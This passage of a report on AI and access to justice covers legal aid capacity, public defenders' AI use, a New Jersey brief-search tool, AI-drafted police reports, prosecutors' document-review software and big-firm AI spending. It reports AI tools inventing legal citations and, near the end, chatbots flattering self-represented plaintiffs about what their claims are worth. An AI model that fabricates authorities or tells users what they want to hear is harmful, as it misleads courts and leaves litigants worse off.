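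Tools for the public also have to hold people's attention. In 2020 the UK's Ministry of Justice tested a chatbot about arrangements for children after a separation. Of 1,121 visitors in 12 days, 26 percent started a conversation, and 15 percent of those, about 44 people, continued past the first exchange. Newer chatbots are much better at conversation. A randomized trial in London is now testing one that gives housing advice, with results due in spring 2027.

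### How far a tenth of staff time goes

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a legal aid office for help, and the staff have 5,000 hours for cases. Each case takes ten hours, four for drafting and six for interviews, negotiation and hearings, so the office can help 500 people and turns away the other 500. These numbers are invented, but the share turned away matches the Legal Services Corporation's figure.

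| What AI does | Hours per case | People helped | People turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Frees a tenth of staff time | 9 | 555 | 445 |
| Halves drafting time | 8 | 625 | 375 |
| Makes drafting free | 6 | 833 | 167 |

Freeing a tenth of staff time lets the office help 55 more people, or 11 percent more. If lawyers spend half the saved time on longer conversations with clients, as the San Francisco clinic did, the gain falls to 26 people.

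Legal aid workers expect more than this. In Everlaw's survey, 46 percent thought using AI to its full potential would let their organisation serve up to 25 percent more clients, 27 percent expected 26 to 50 percent more, and 17 percent expected a larger increase. In the example, serving 50 percent more clients would require cutting drafting time per case from four hours to 40 minutes, including the time to check the draft.

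Better intake could also lead more people to ask for help. If a phone line that answers at night brought in 1,400 applicants instead of 1,000, the office with a tenth more time would still help 555 and would now turn away 845. Staff at the Missouri office and others have asked whether round-the-clock intake will overwhelm them. Intake software could still help those 845 people if it gave them reliable information or referred them elsewhere.

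### What remains when drafting is cheap

Even if drafting took no staff time, the office in the example would still turn away one person in six, because someone would have to interview witnesses, negotiate and go to hearings. It could help more tenants by preparing their papers and leaving them to appear alone. But in the Massachusetts District Court trial, tenants with that kind of help kept their homes about half as often as those offered a lawyer for the whole case.

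Client confidentiality limits which tools an office can use. Everlaw's respondents ranked data privacy as their greatest concern, just ahead of fabricated or poor-quality answers. Austin's clinic asks each client for consent before using AI. Lone Star Legal Aid decided to run its models on its own equipment, partly to protect client data and partly to avoid paying for each use, but it then has to maintain that equipment.

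The same respondents ranked cost well below privacy. One reason may be that vendors such as Everlaw give nonprofits free access, though they can withdraw it. Free access also does not cover the work of testing the software. Tripp notes that models and legal sources keep changing, so an organisation must keep checking a chatbot's answers after launch. In December 2025 the Legal Services Corporation gave $4.2 million to 32 technology projects, an average of about $131,000 each, according to the Pro Bono Institute's *AI and Technology Help Bridge Access to Justice*. Cuts to general funding would matter more than these grants. If the office in the example lost a tenth of its staff, it would be back to helping 500 people, even with AI.

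Chien argues that doubling every legal aid lawyer's productivity would still leave a huge gap, since many people do not know that help exists. She and Kim see more potential in tools that legal aid lawyers design and the public uses directly. Their example is Rasa, which a legal aid lawyer started in Utah to help people clear old criminal records. Chien recalls its founder saying that it served about 10,000 people in its first year, whereas legal aid in the state had helped only hundreds the year before. Utah made this possible by loosening its rules on who may provide legal services. Record clearing also suits software unusually well, because eligibility depends largely on fixed rules and there is no landlord or debt collector on the other side.

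## Public defenders and prosecutors

A person accused of a crime faces the state, and governments had the largest advantages in most of the studies of appeals. The state also gets the evidence first. Police interview witnesses, seize phones and record encounters on body cameras, and the defense sees most of this evidence only when prosecutors hand it over.

A criminal defendant has some protections that a tenant lacks. She is unlikely to lose by default, and prosecutors must give the defense important evidence that helps it, even if the defense doesn't ask for it. The entry gap therefore matters less in criminal cases than the work-quality gap.

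A public defender's office is a repeat player too. Its lawyers know the judges and have years of old motions on file. The client usually has only this one case, and the office may have very little time for it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanors for a defender in Utah and as many as 1,000 clients for some in Louisiana. If 1,000 clients are a year's work, a lawyer who works 2,000 hours has two hours for each.

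### What defenders want from AI

Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixteen were current or former public defenders, six of whom now teach law, and the other was an investigator. The researchers wrote personally to more than 150 lawyers, but few replied, partly because university and office rules often barred paying them. All 17 had tried AI, but ten had never used it for work.

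The researchers expected to talk mainly about legal research. The participants described a much wider job, which Cheong and colleagues divided into five areas.

| Area of work | Uses participants saw for AI | Limits they described |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence investigation | Transcribing recordings, finding a moment in a video, removing duplicate records | Someone must check the result against the original |
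| Legal research and writing | Surveying the law, getting started on an unfamiliar topic | Answers cite real cases that do not support the point |
| Client communication and support | Putting letters into plain language | Clients want to tell a person about painful things |
| Courtroom representation | Preparing questions for witnesses | A lawyer cannot stop mid-argument to check an answer |
| Defense strategy | Listing the pros and cons of each option | Choices depend on the client's wishes and on local knowledge |

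Sixteen of the 17 were eager to use AI on evidence. One had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Another said prosecutors had handed over 12 hours of video, about ten of them unrelated to the crime. Eight wanted software that could find a particular moment, such as when an officer reads a suspect his rights. One defender said even a plain transcript would help, because "I read a lot faster than I can hear".

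Under the Louisiana caseload, a lawyer with two hours per client cannot watch 12 hours of video. If software found the two hours that matter, she could watch them, but her caseload would still leave her no time to meet the client.

Participants saw the least use for AI in the courtroom and in strategy, where the office's own experience counts most. One said that lawyers in Atlantic County, New Jersey, get to know its prosecutors and judges in a way AI could not replicate. Another warned that judges may not behave as their written opinions suggest, so a tool that learned from those opinions would mislead a new lawyer. Galanter listed such relationships among a repeat player's advantages, and defenders already have some.

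Some of the work that most affects a client's sentence has little to do with documents. One participant described a client who grew up with a violent father. Once the judge could consider that history, the likely sentence fell from 5–10 years to 3–5 years. Someone had to earn the client's trust to learn this. Participants saw no meaningful use for AI in such work and wanted more social workers.

### What stops them

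Cost was one of four barriers to using AI. A private lawyer who takes public defense cases in Washington State could not afford Westlaw and relied on the free database that came with her bar membership. Defenders on government salaries may have a subscription, but their county must approve each new purchase. Some offices also told staff to avoid AI outside Lexis and Westlaw. More than half of the participants found the AI output unhelpful or unreliable.

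All the participants worried about confidentiality, and most would not put a client's details into a tool that their office had not approved. Prosecutors sometimes hand over sensitive files, such as bank records and warrants that name informants, only if the defense agrees not to submit them to AI systems. Two participants said that these agreements rule out even automatic transcription. The prosecution can then limit how the defense reads the evidence as well as when it receives it. Courts are unlikely to abandon the agreements because they protect informants and witnesses, but the agreements could allow software that runs on the defender's own computers.

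Cheong and colleagues recommend such software. They think open models, whose weights anyone can download, are good enough for sorting and summarising evidence, and some now run on ordinary laptops. An office would still need technical staff to set them up and test them.

### Searching one office's own briefs

New Jersey public defenders who get a case outside their specialty often ask a colleague for a past brief on the same issue. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that the researchers built with the office to find such briefs faster. It covers 2,896 appeal briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. Large firms also build private systems on their own records, but this one belongs to an office whose clients cannot pay for a lawyer.

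The tool divides these documents into about 140,000 paragraphs and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts a defender's question in the same way and returns the five paragraphs whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model also summarises each result to help the lawyer decide whether to open the brief. The summary is hidden until she clicks on it, carries a warning and cannot be copied into a document.

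Experienced defenders tested the tool with 194 questions and judged most of the paragraphs it returned, marking 66 percent of those as relevant. This figure doesn't measure how many relevant paragraphs the tool missed, so Stammbach and colleagues built a public test from 170 of the questions and a set of publicly available documents. The best of eight search models put only 37 percent of the relevant paragraphs in its top five results. Questions had about three relevant paragraphs on average, so a typical search missed about two.

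On the office's private data, the best score was 52 percent. That figure overstates the model's performance, because the first version of the tool used the same model and defenders mostly judged paragraphs it had picked. Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion. When another annotator with law school experience checked 100 results from the public test, the two sets of judgments agreed only moderately.

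Some of the failures were specific to defense work. One lawyer searched for "reverse 404(b)", a rule that lets the defense introduce someone else's past acts to show that the client is innocent. The models returned only paragraphs about the ordinary rule, which prosecutors typically use to introduce the defendant's own past acts. Of the searches by keyword or rule number, 38 percent returned nothing helpful.

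Training on standard legal datasets, including one of bar exam questions, made the models worse at answering defenders' questions, but training on artificial questions modelled on the defenders' real ones helped. When the software also wrote a short legal analysis before searching, a small model improved from 27 to 36 percent and nearly matched the best large one. An office with little money may therefore gain more from collecting a few hundred of its own lawyers' questions than from using a bigger model.

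### Why New Jersey rejected a chatbot

The office had first considered a tool that would answer legal questions directly. Defenders gave NotebookLM, Google's product for querying documents, a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions. They found problems in 66 percent of the answers. Some cited nonexistent authorities or the wrong source, some missed a legal distinction, and others were incomplete, long-winded or irrelevant. Stammbach and colleagues considered this unacceptable when a mistake can affect whether a client goes to prison.

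The test was exploratory, and newer models may do better. It also counted any flaw as a problem, so it doesn't show how many answers would have harmed a case. The office was also concerned that case details sent to a commercial model might lose their legal protection and have to be disclosed. The search tool runs on open models within the state's own computer systems.

Stammbach and colleagues also considered having the tool search all state and federal case law, but rejected the idea because it might return rulings that are no longer valid. They cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions. Commercial research products warn users about such cases, but software still can't detect them reliably without the vendors' data. Searching the defenders' own files avoids part of the problem because they include alerts about overturned cases.

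The tool gives a junior defender one of a repeat player's main advantages, the use of arguments that more experienced colleagues have already worked out. But only the office's own attorneys can use it, so private lawyers who take public cases elsewhere do not benefit. Stammbach and colleagues did not measure how much time the tool saved or whether it changed any rulings.

### Police reports

On the prosecution side, AI enters a case before a prosecutor sees it. Axon, the dominant seller of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns the camera's audio into a draft police report. Its chief executive has said that this could free up 25 percent of an officer's time, according to Techdirt's *body cameras* page. Tim Cushing, who writes the page, sees nothing to suggest that the reports are any better, and he points to a Utah incident in which a report written by AI software said that an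 officer had turned into a frog.

A reader will notice an error as absurd as the frog, but an invented date or action is harder to spot. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* advises defense lawyers to treat any AI-assisted report as unreliable until they have traced each fact to its source. Law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson coined the title phrase in 2025 to describe the threat that such reports pose to criminal investigations. Defenders often use the police report to decide which parts of a video to watch, so an error in the report could lead them to skip the footage that would expose it.

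Checking every fact also takes time that defenders don't have. If the officer saves half an hour on the report and the defender spends an hour comparing it with the recording, the software has moved work from the better-funded side to the poorer one. Cushing expects officers to spend the time they save on more stops. If that led to more arrests, defenders would also have more clients.

### Evidence that prosecutors never see

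Prosecutors use AI mostly to manage the same large volume of recordings and files. Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, review evidence with AI, though the district attorney says people remain in control, according to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) says prosecutors elsewhere use it to speed up discovery and to look for old convictions that may deserve a shorter sentence. Searching for those convictions could help people who have no lawyer.

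The main legal risk concerns evidence that favours the defendant. Prosecutors have had to disclose important evidence that points to innocence or undermines a witness since the Supreme Court's 1963 ruling in the case of John Brady, who had been sentenced to death after prosecutors hid another man's confession. *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to this duty when prosecutors search with a form of predictive coding that keeps learning. Each time a reviewer marks a document as relevant, the software moves similar documents up the review list.

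Suppose prosecutors have seized 100,000 emails. Five hundred discuss a fraud, and they all come from the same few people in the same month and share a code word. Ten others, from different people in a different year, show that the defendant was not involved. A reviewer marks the first few fraud emails, the software quickly finds the rest, and she stops when no more appear. Nobody has read the ten emails or knows they exist.

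Hartline and colleagues simulated situations like this one with artificial data. In their simulations, the software could either hide or help find evidence favorable to the defense, depending on its settings and on how the evidence was distributed. Running the software twice, first for evidence of guilt and then only for evidence that helps the defense, worked better in some situations. The researchers did not test commercial products or real cases, or estimate how often software hides evidence this way.

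The defense could seldom find out whether the prosecution's software had missed favourable evidence. In civil cases, one side sometimes checks the other's search by reviewing a sample of the documents the software rejected, but prosecutors may be entitled to withhold those. Courts have not settled whether prosecutors break the disclosure rule when they fail to hand over favourable evidence that no person has seen. Hartline and colleagues argue that prosecutors should be liable anyway, which would give them a reason to search properly. They cite a study of 386 rulings from 2004 to 2022, which found that 42 percent of violations were unintentional.

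### Evidence that defenders never read

Some states avoid part of this problem by making prosecutors hand over most of their files. The defense must then search those files itself. Braun (2026), in *Data Show that Many Defense Attorneys Skip Reviewing Discovery Evidence*, summarises a study he wrote with two law professors, which found that many defense attorneys never review the evidence that prosecutors provide.

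How accurate a defender's software needs to be depends on what would happen without it. A search that finds 70 percent of the useful moments in 200 hours of video is a large improvement if nobody would have opened the files, but a loss if it replaces a careful lawyer who would have found 90 percent. The lawyers whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed all insisted that a person must verify AI output, but checking whether software has missed something in those 200 hours means watching most of them. The danger is that a careful lawyer under pressure will start to trust the software's summary.

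Jenia Iontcheva Turner, one of Braun's co-authors, has since surveyed prosecutors and defense attorneys about AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), both groups appear to use it cautiously, for tasks where they think mistakes are unlikely or easy to catch. The district attorney and the public defender in Ventura County, California, also described a cautious approach at a public forum, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders* (2026). Both sides face legal risks. A prosecutor who relies on AI and misses evidence favourable to the defendant may violate the defendant's rights, and a defender who does the same may have given her client constitutionally inadequate help.

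### False citations in Nevada County

Prosecutors in another California county were less careful. In August 2025 the nonprofit Civil Rights Corps challenged the jailing of Kyle Kjoller, a defendant in Nevada County. The district attorney's office replied with a brief that cited eight cases, three of which did not exist, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. The office blamed clerical errors.

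The district attorney, Jesse Wilson, then admitted that AI had caused mistakes in one brief but not in Kjoller's case, and blamed human error for mistakes in two other filings, the ABA Journal reported. By February 2026 the office had acknowledged that the false citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, written by Kjoller's own lawyers at Civil Rights Corps. Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* reports that prosecutors also admitted that AI errors had affected four cases and took one prosecutor off all casework.

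That August an appeals court appointed a judge to investigate and consider sanctions. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026) describes a sworn statement by Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who handled three of the four cases. Maxwell said that her supervisor had urged staff to use AI without any policy or training, and later refused to let her report the errors immediately. She made these claims while arguing that she should not face sanctions, and the office did not immediately respond to Johnson's questions.

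Johnson calls these some of the only known cases in the country in which public prosecutors have done this. In England, Crown Prosecution Service lawyers also cited two fake cases to the High Court, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026).

The Nevada County errors show that a larger budget does not guarantee careful work, but they also suggest that underfunding the defense makes such errors harder to catch. Kjoller's lawyers told the California Supreme Court that the public defender handles most of the county's criminal cases on less than half of the district attorney's budget. They argued that neither the defenders nor the trial judges could check every citation in every prosecution brief. Their petition, quoted in Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*, is one side's argument. Its budget comparison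 covers one small county and leaves out the police, who gather much of the prosecution's evidence on a separate budget.

### Who supplies the tools

The two sides buy from some of the same companies, but police and prosecutors also have products designed for their work.

| Tool | Who uses it | Supplier | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One | Police | Axon | The chief executive's estimate of time saved |
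| RelativityOne, which ranks documents for review | US Justice Department | Relativity | Hartline and colleagues' simulations of similar software |
| Commercial tools for reviewing evidence | The offices of three people in the interview study | Several vendors | Users' own accounts |
| Search of past briefs | New Jersey's public defender | Princeton researchers and the office | Defenders' ratings and a public test |

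More than half of the people Cheong and colleagues interviewed mentioned commercial products that they or other defender offices used. The researchers worry that dependence on vendors will leave poorly funded offices further behind, partly because offices have no public test for checking vendors' promises about accuracy or confidentiality. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) raise a different concern about tools built for prosecutors. Voters can remove a district attorney whose charging policy they dislike, but they can't remove a company whose software influences that policy.

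Office size also matters on the defense side. In 2024 the Los Angeles County Public Defender had more than 700 attorneys and received reports, some of them handwritten, from 99 police agencies. It used AI to digitise them instead of hiring a large data entry staff, according to *An AI primer for prosecutors on its peril and potential* (Holley, 2024). A solo lawyer who takes court appointments gets the same kinds of files without the staff or the software. Turner calls for public investment to give criminal lawyers generally access to reliable tools. A report for NACDL goes further and says that defense lawyers have an "ethical obligation" to adopt certain AI tools responsibly, according to ABA Journal's *Defense attorneys should cautiously adopt AI, new study says*.

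None of this research measures whether AI on either side has changed case results for defendants, such as how often charges are dropped, what plea deals people accept or how long they spend in prison. An office without enough AI licences for everyone could assign them by lottery and compare the results, much as legal aid offices did with their lawyers' time. It would need to count the evidence defenders found and the motions they won as well as the verdicts, because a lawyer who finds a useful video may get the charge reduced before any trial.

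## Large firms and corporate litigants

Large law firms, whose clients are mostly companies, can afford to build their own software, while many public defenders need county approval to buy a single new subscription. If money buys better tools and better tools help win cases, the gap between rich and poor litigants should widen most where these firms are involved.

### Kirkland's platform

Kirkland & Ellis, which has the highest revenue of any law firm in the world, announced in May 2026 that it would spend $500 million on its own AI platform. It expected to spend about $100 million of that in 2026 and the rest over the next few years, according to Global Legal Post's *Kirkland to invest $500m building own AI platform*. The firm is funding the platform from its revenue, and the first year's spending is a little under 1 percent of the $10.6 billion it brought in during 2025.

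Outside companies work on the platform alongside Kirkland's engineers but may not sell the technology to anyone else, because Kirkland owns all of it or has the right to own it. In *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*, Saunders contrasts this with a deal between the law firm Freshfields and Anthropic, which lets Anthropic sell the resulting products to rival firms.

Kirkland told reporters that its AI and innovation team has more than 180 engineers and data scientists, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026). It also reported about 50 dedicated AI engineers, most of them from partner companies, so the larger figure probably includes people who do other work. More than 250 of the firm's lawyers help design the tools, including about 100 equity partners, who own the firm.

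Kirkland's chair, Jon Ballis, said the firm wanted to "take the collective intelligence of our institution" and make it available to all its lawyers. A junior lawyer could then see how the firm's most senior people had handled the same problem. The firm can replace the underlying language model without rebuilding the platform, and it treats its own records as the more valuable asset.

Most firms were spending far less a year earlier. Citigroup's law firm group surveyed firms in 2025 and found that they spent 0.11 percent of revenue on generative AI (Strom 2025, *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay*). At that rate Kirkland would spend less than $12 million a year. The Citi figure is probably too low, since many firms were on free trials or discounted licences, and some may not have counted price rises on older research products with added AI. The chief knowledge services officer at another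 firm put the share at up to 0.5 percent. The head of McDermott Will & Emery mused about spending $30 million a year, or about 1.3 percent of his firm's revenue.

Kirkland's budget is 1 percent of its revenue, which is not extraordinary. But a firm with revenue of $20 million that spent the same share would have $200,000 a year, enough for licences and perhaps one engineer.

Announced totals can also be misleading. In November 2026 the firm A&O Shearman committed $1.1 billion over five years, more than twice Kirkland's figure. Most of that is the time lawyers will spend developing AI tools, at least 3 percent of each practice's hours. LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) values that time at about $555 million, and the firm has not said how much of the rest is cash.

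### Deals and lawsuits

None of these firms has published how much of its AI budget goes to litigation. The products they have announced are mostly for deals. Kirkland & Ellis built its first with the data company Palantir to help private equity managers raise money from investors. The firm lists the product's uses as drafting fund documents, tracking obligations to investors and checking compliance, and does not mention lawsuits (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Latham & Watkins is building fund formation tools with the legal AI company Harvey (Lewallen, 2026).

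Some plans do involve lawsuits. Linklaters has formed a team to build AI tools for clients and suggests they could, for example, sort thousands of claim forms to find the strongest cases, according to Global Legal Post's *Kirkland co-builds AI platform with tech firm Palantir*. Kirkland's litigators will presumably benefit somewhat from a platform meant for the whole firm. Still, very little of the $500 million that anyone can trace so far would help a company beat an employee or a tenant.

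Morgan & Morgan, a firm that represents individuals and calls itself the largest injury law firm in the United States, has the largest announced technology budget for litigation. It plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI and other technology over ten years. LawFuel's *Morgan & Morgan Bets $1 Billion On Its Own AI* (2026) puts this at about 4 percent of the firm's estimated revenue.

| Firm | Commitment | What it includes | Main known use |
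|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland & Ellis | $500 million over 3–4 years | Cash | Private equity fundraising |
| A&O Shearman | $1.1 billion over 5 years | Mostly lawyers' time | Contracts, investment funds |
| Morgan & Morgan | At least $1 billion over 10 years | AI and other technology | Injury lawsuits |

Morgan & Morgan had already spent $300 million on its AI system, MX2. The software extracts medical information, finds police reports, writes letters demanding payment and helps prepare for trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Morgan & Morgan Plans to Spend $1B on AI Platform* (2026). A person hurt in a car accident can benefit from it by hiring the firm, if the claim is large enough for the firm to take. The firm plans to license MX2 to other law firms from late 2027. A tenant facing eviction or a person sued over credit card debt is unlikely to benefit, because neither has an award to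 share with a lawyer.

Insurers' lawyers say that tools like these have already changed trials. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) quotes a Massachusetts defense lawyer who faced Morgan & Morgan in a brain injury case. He said that within an hour of seeing the list of potential jurors, his opponents had the jurors' social media posts, property records and employment details on their laptops, while he had much less information.

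Some injury firms also test their arguments online on as many as 1,200 mock jurors, at less than $60 each. That could cost up to $72,000, which is affordable in a case worth millions but not in one worth $5,000. *JuryBall*, a $200 book on the method by three trial lawyers, describes a client whom the other side offered $15 million. Mock juries suggested that even a bad result at trial would bring at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. The lawyers chose that example to promote the method. Insurers have reason to blame rising awards on their opponents' software, and Rabb doesn't compare verdicts with and without it.

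### How private data could improve a tool

Suppose a law firm has defended a supermarket chain against 300 claims of unfair dismissal, and the records are scattered across emails, drafts and billing files. The firm first has software read the records and fill in one row of a table for each claim: the type of claim, the court, the judge, the employee's lawyer, each motion and its result, the first demand and the amount paid. Each row links to its source documents.

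When a company receives its 301st employee claim, its software finds the 20 most similar past claims. A language model uses those files to draft a motion based on one that the same judge granted. The software also reports that the 20 claims settled for a median of $18,000, and that the employee's lawyer, who now wants $90,000, accepted less than $25,000 in four earlier cases. The company offers $15,000. When the case ends, the software adds the result to its data, which slightly improves the estimate for the next claim.

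The kinds of record in this invented example differ in how hard they are to replace. Filed briefs are usually public, and a general model can often draft a comparable argument from published law. The firm's internal memos are private, but a good textbook may cover much of the same material.

Records on judges are public too, and one firm may have too few cases before a judge to rely on its own experience. If the judge granted seven of the firm's ten motions, her true rate of granting such motions could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. A company that collects rulings from every case before her can estimate that rate much better. Settlement amounts are the hardest data to replace with public records because the parties seldom disclose them, and the Engstroms expected repeat players to keep these data to themselves.

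There is little evidence yet that private data makes these platforms better. Kirkland gave Bloomberg Law no measure for judging its investment. Saunders notes that Kirkland built a database of terms from past mergers about a decade ago and thinks it gave the firm an edge that rivals could not easily copy, but he does not measure that edge, and the data came from deals rather than litigation. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* (2026) quotes an executive at a legal services company who says that how firms use their people's knowledge is "the only thing that is going to matter", but it gives no measurements to support that opinion.

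The best evidence involves older software or other kinds of legal organizations, not large firms using current models. Allstate's payments on injury claims fell by about a fifth after it adopted the claims software Colossus, though some of the drop may have come from what the insurer left out of the data. New Jersey's public defenders got better search results from a model trained on questions like their own.

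General models have weakened part of the argument for private systems. In the student trial described earlier, o1-preview improved work at least as much as a paid legal product, and ChatGPT matched three legal products for accuracy in Vals AI's test. These results suggest that a large firm's advantage in research and drafting is shrinking. But the tests covered publicly available law and gave no participant a firm's settlement history, so they don't measure the firm's advantage in pricing a claim.

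Some firms buy AI tools instead of building their own. Polsinelli bought Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and a business version of ChatGPT and adds its own features to them. Kirkland partner Erica Berthou argues that such products serve a "common denominator" because their makers train them on widely available knowledge. Dom Conte, who co-founded a company that builds AI for law firms, says that firms using vendors' tools teach the vendors how legal work is done. If he is right, some of the large firms' know-how will end up in products that anyone can buy.

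### Who can get court records in bulk

The federal courts sell their records through a website called PACER. Under a fee schedule that took effect in 2020, it charges 10 cents a page, capped at $3 for most documents, and waives the fees of anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter. A worker can therefore read the papers in her own case for little or nothing. Judges' opinions are free to everyone. But to learn which arguments work in cases like hers, she would also need the motions and briefs behind those opinions, and 5,000 filings of 20 pages each would cost $10,000 in fees alone.

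Companies that have already paid for the records sell access to the results. LexisNexis' Lex Machina covers more than 1,300 venues, including the federal courts and a growing number of state courts, according to *Labor and Employment Federal Litigation Trends 2026* (LexisNexis, 2026). LexisNexis markets the data to law firms and corporate legal departments for choosing courts, planning motions and negotiating settlements. It offers them a free demonstration and lists no price in that announcement.

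State records are more uneven. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) notes that nationwide data on debt suits is not readily available. It relied on data from a consulting firm, January Advisors, which had individual filings from only some states and only totals for Texas. A debt buyer that sues in all those places has its own results from each, so it knows which courts reject incomplete paperwork. A defendant's lawyer would have to piece that together.

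### AI use by firm size

Small firms seem to use AI nearly as often as large ones, but they lag in using it to increase their income. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 71 percent of solo lawyers and 75 percent of small firms use it for legal work.

| | Solo | Small | Mid-market | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for legal work | 71% | 75% | n/a | n/a |
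| Earn more revenue with AI | Under 33% | Under 33% | n/a | Nearly 60% |
| Have not changed their prices because of AI | 86% | 78% | 51% | 46% |

Clio, which sells software to law firms, including small ones, gives no sample size in its announcement of these results. It recommends that small firms replace general chatbots with specialised legal AI, which it also sells.

Revenue also doesn't measure how much help a firm's clients get. Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 to contest an eviction, and AI cuts the work from ten hours to five. If she takes on 10 tenants instead of 5, her revenue doubles and five more tenants have a lawyer. If she keeps the same clients and works fewer hours, her revenue stays the same and no more tenants get help. A large firm can raise revenue by charging companies more for faster deals, which doesn't help tenants either. The row on prices matters more for access to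 lawyers. If most small firms charge what they did before, people who couldn't afford them probably still can't, unless they pay by the hour and now need fewer hours.

A larger survey has a published sample but includes few people from large firms. The legal software company 8am questioned more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025, LawNext reports, and 69 percent used generative AI at work. Forty-six percent said their firm had adopted general AI tools, rising to 58 percent at firms with more than 20 lawyers. But only 5 percent of respondents, about 65 people, worked at firms that size, so the 58 percent could be off by 12 points in either direction. More than half of all respondents said their firm offered no training in responsible use and had no plans to.

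### What self-represented plaintiffs cost companies

Companies now face more opponents who use a chatbot instead of a lawyer. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted about 4,100 employment suits by self-represented plaintiffs in 2024 and 6,400 in 2025. Its paper *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* puts the rise at 49 percent, though the rounded figures give 56 percent. The firm reports that suits filed by lawyers grew by only 15 percent. Lex Machina's count for the federal courts is lower, but it more than doubled, from 2,052 in 2021 to 4,388 in 2025. Baker Donelson, which also defends employers, cites those figures in *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation*.

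These firms say that self-represented plaintiffs used to struggle with the rules and give up early, but that one may now answer a filing within half an hour. FordHarrison's *Hey Claude* (2026) describes a plaintiff who filed 29 motions and sent the employer 236 written questions, 144 requests to admit facts and 38 requests for documents. The employer's lawyers have to read all of it and check whether the cited cases exist.

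In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom 2026), Fisher Phillips partner Kristin White estimates that defending such a case costs about 10 to 15 percent more than a typical employment claim. Her colleague Steve Cupp suggests that companies budget for the same increase. Both figures are impressions from lawyers who earn fees from the extra work, but they agree in direction with court records, in which activity per self-represented case rose by more than a third.

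Employers' lawyers advise companies to respond in several ways:

- ask early for dismissal because the plaintiff missed a deadline or skipped a required complaint to a government agency;
- check every citation and ask the judge for penalties when one is false;
- ask for a court order limiting requests for evidence;
- demand the plaintiff's conversations with the chatbot, which may not be confidential as talks with a lawyer would be;
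- go to trial, where a chatbot can't question a witness.

Each of these is easier for a company that has done it before. A Delaware court went further and excused one employer from answering any more filings unless the judge told it to. Recovering legal fees is harder. One firm asked for more than $210,000 in fees for time spent on a plaintiff's invented citations and repeated motions, and the judge awarded about $66,000.

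### Do higher defense costs give plaintiffs leverage?

A company may settle a weak case if fighting it would cost more, and lawyers call the settlement price the case's nuisance value. Suppose an employer would spend $40,000 to get a claim dismissed, and the plaintiff has a 2 percent chance of winning $100,000. The employer should be willing to pay up to $42,000, the cost of its defense plus an expected loss of $2,000. If AI raises the cost of that defense by 15 percent, to $46,000, the limit rises to $48,000, which gives the plaintiff $6,000 more bargaining room even though her case is no stronger.

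But a repeat player must also consider future plaintiffs. If every five settlements encourage one more person to sue, at a cost of another $48,000, each settlement adds $9,600 in expected costs. The employer's settlement limit then falls to $38,400, less than before AI. Fisher Phillips tells clients that nuisance value has increased, but that they should weigh it against "encouraging more AI-fueled suits". A family business that expects to be sued only once doesn't face this added cost, so it may be more likely to pay. If so, AI would give one-shot plaintiffs the most leverage against other one-shotters.

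The plaintiff also has to ask for less than the limit. White says that self-represented plaintiffs now want hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the company can no longer settle for a small sum and has to fight. The lawyers blame chatbots that agree with their users about what a claim is worth. Under the numbers above, a woman who demands $300,000 gets nothing from an employer that would have paid her $35,000.

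The available figures show little sign of a large gain. Among federal employment cases that ended between 2023 and 2025, 29 percent settled when the plaintiff was self-represented, compared with 77 percent when the plaintiff had a lawyer. The gap is partly due to lawyers turning down weak claims, and the figures don't show whether the rate for self-represented plaintiffs has changed since chatbots arrived. Among self-represented federal cases of all kinds, the share that settled within six months rose only slightly, as described earlier. Settlement amounts are mostly private, but Fisher Phillips describes one employer that settled for a sum far from the norm for such a case after a plaintiff filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages.

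Plaintiffs who refuse to settle rarely win. In federal cases decided on the merits, employers prevailed by more than 40 to 1, a ratio similar to that of the previous five years, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (2026). Many plaintiffs lost because they missed deadlines or hadn't first complained to an agency. Better-written filings can't fix a missed deadline, though a chatbot could have warned an employee who asked in time.

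### Debt collectors and other bulk filers

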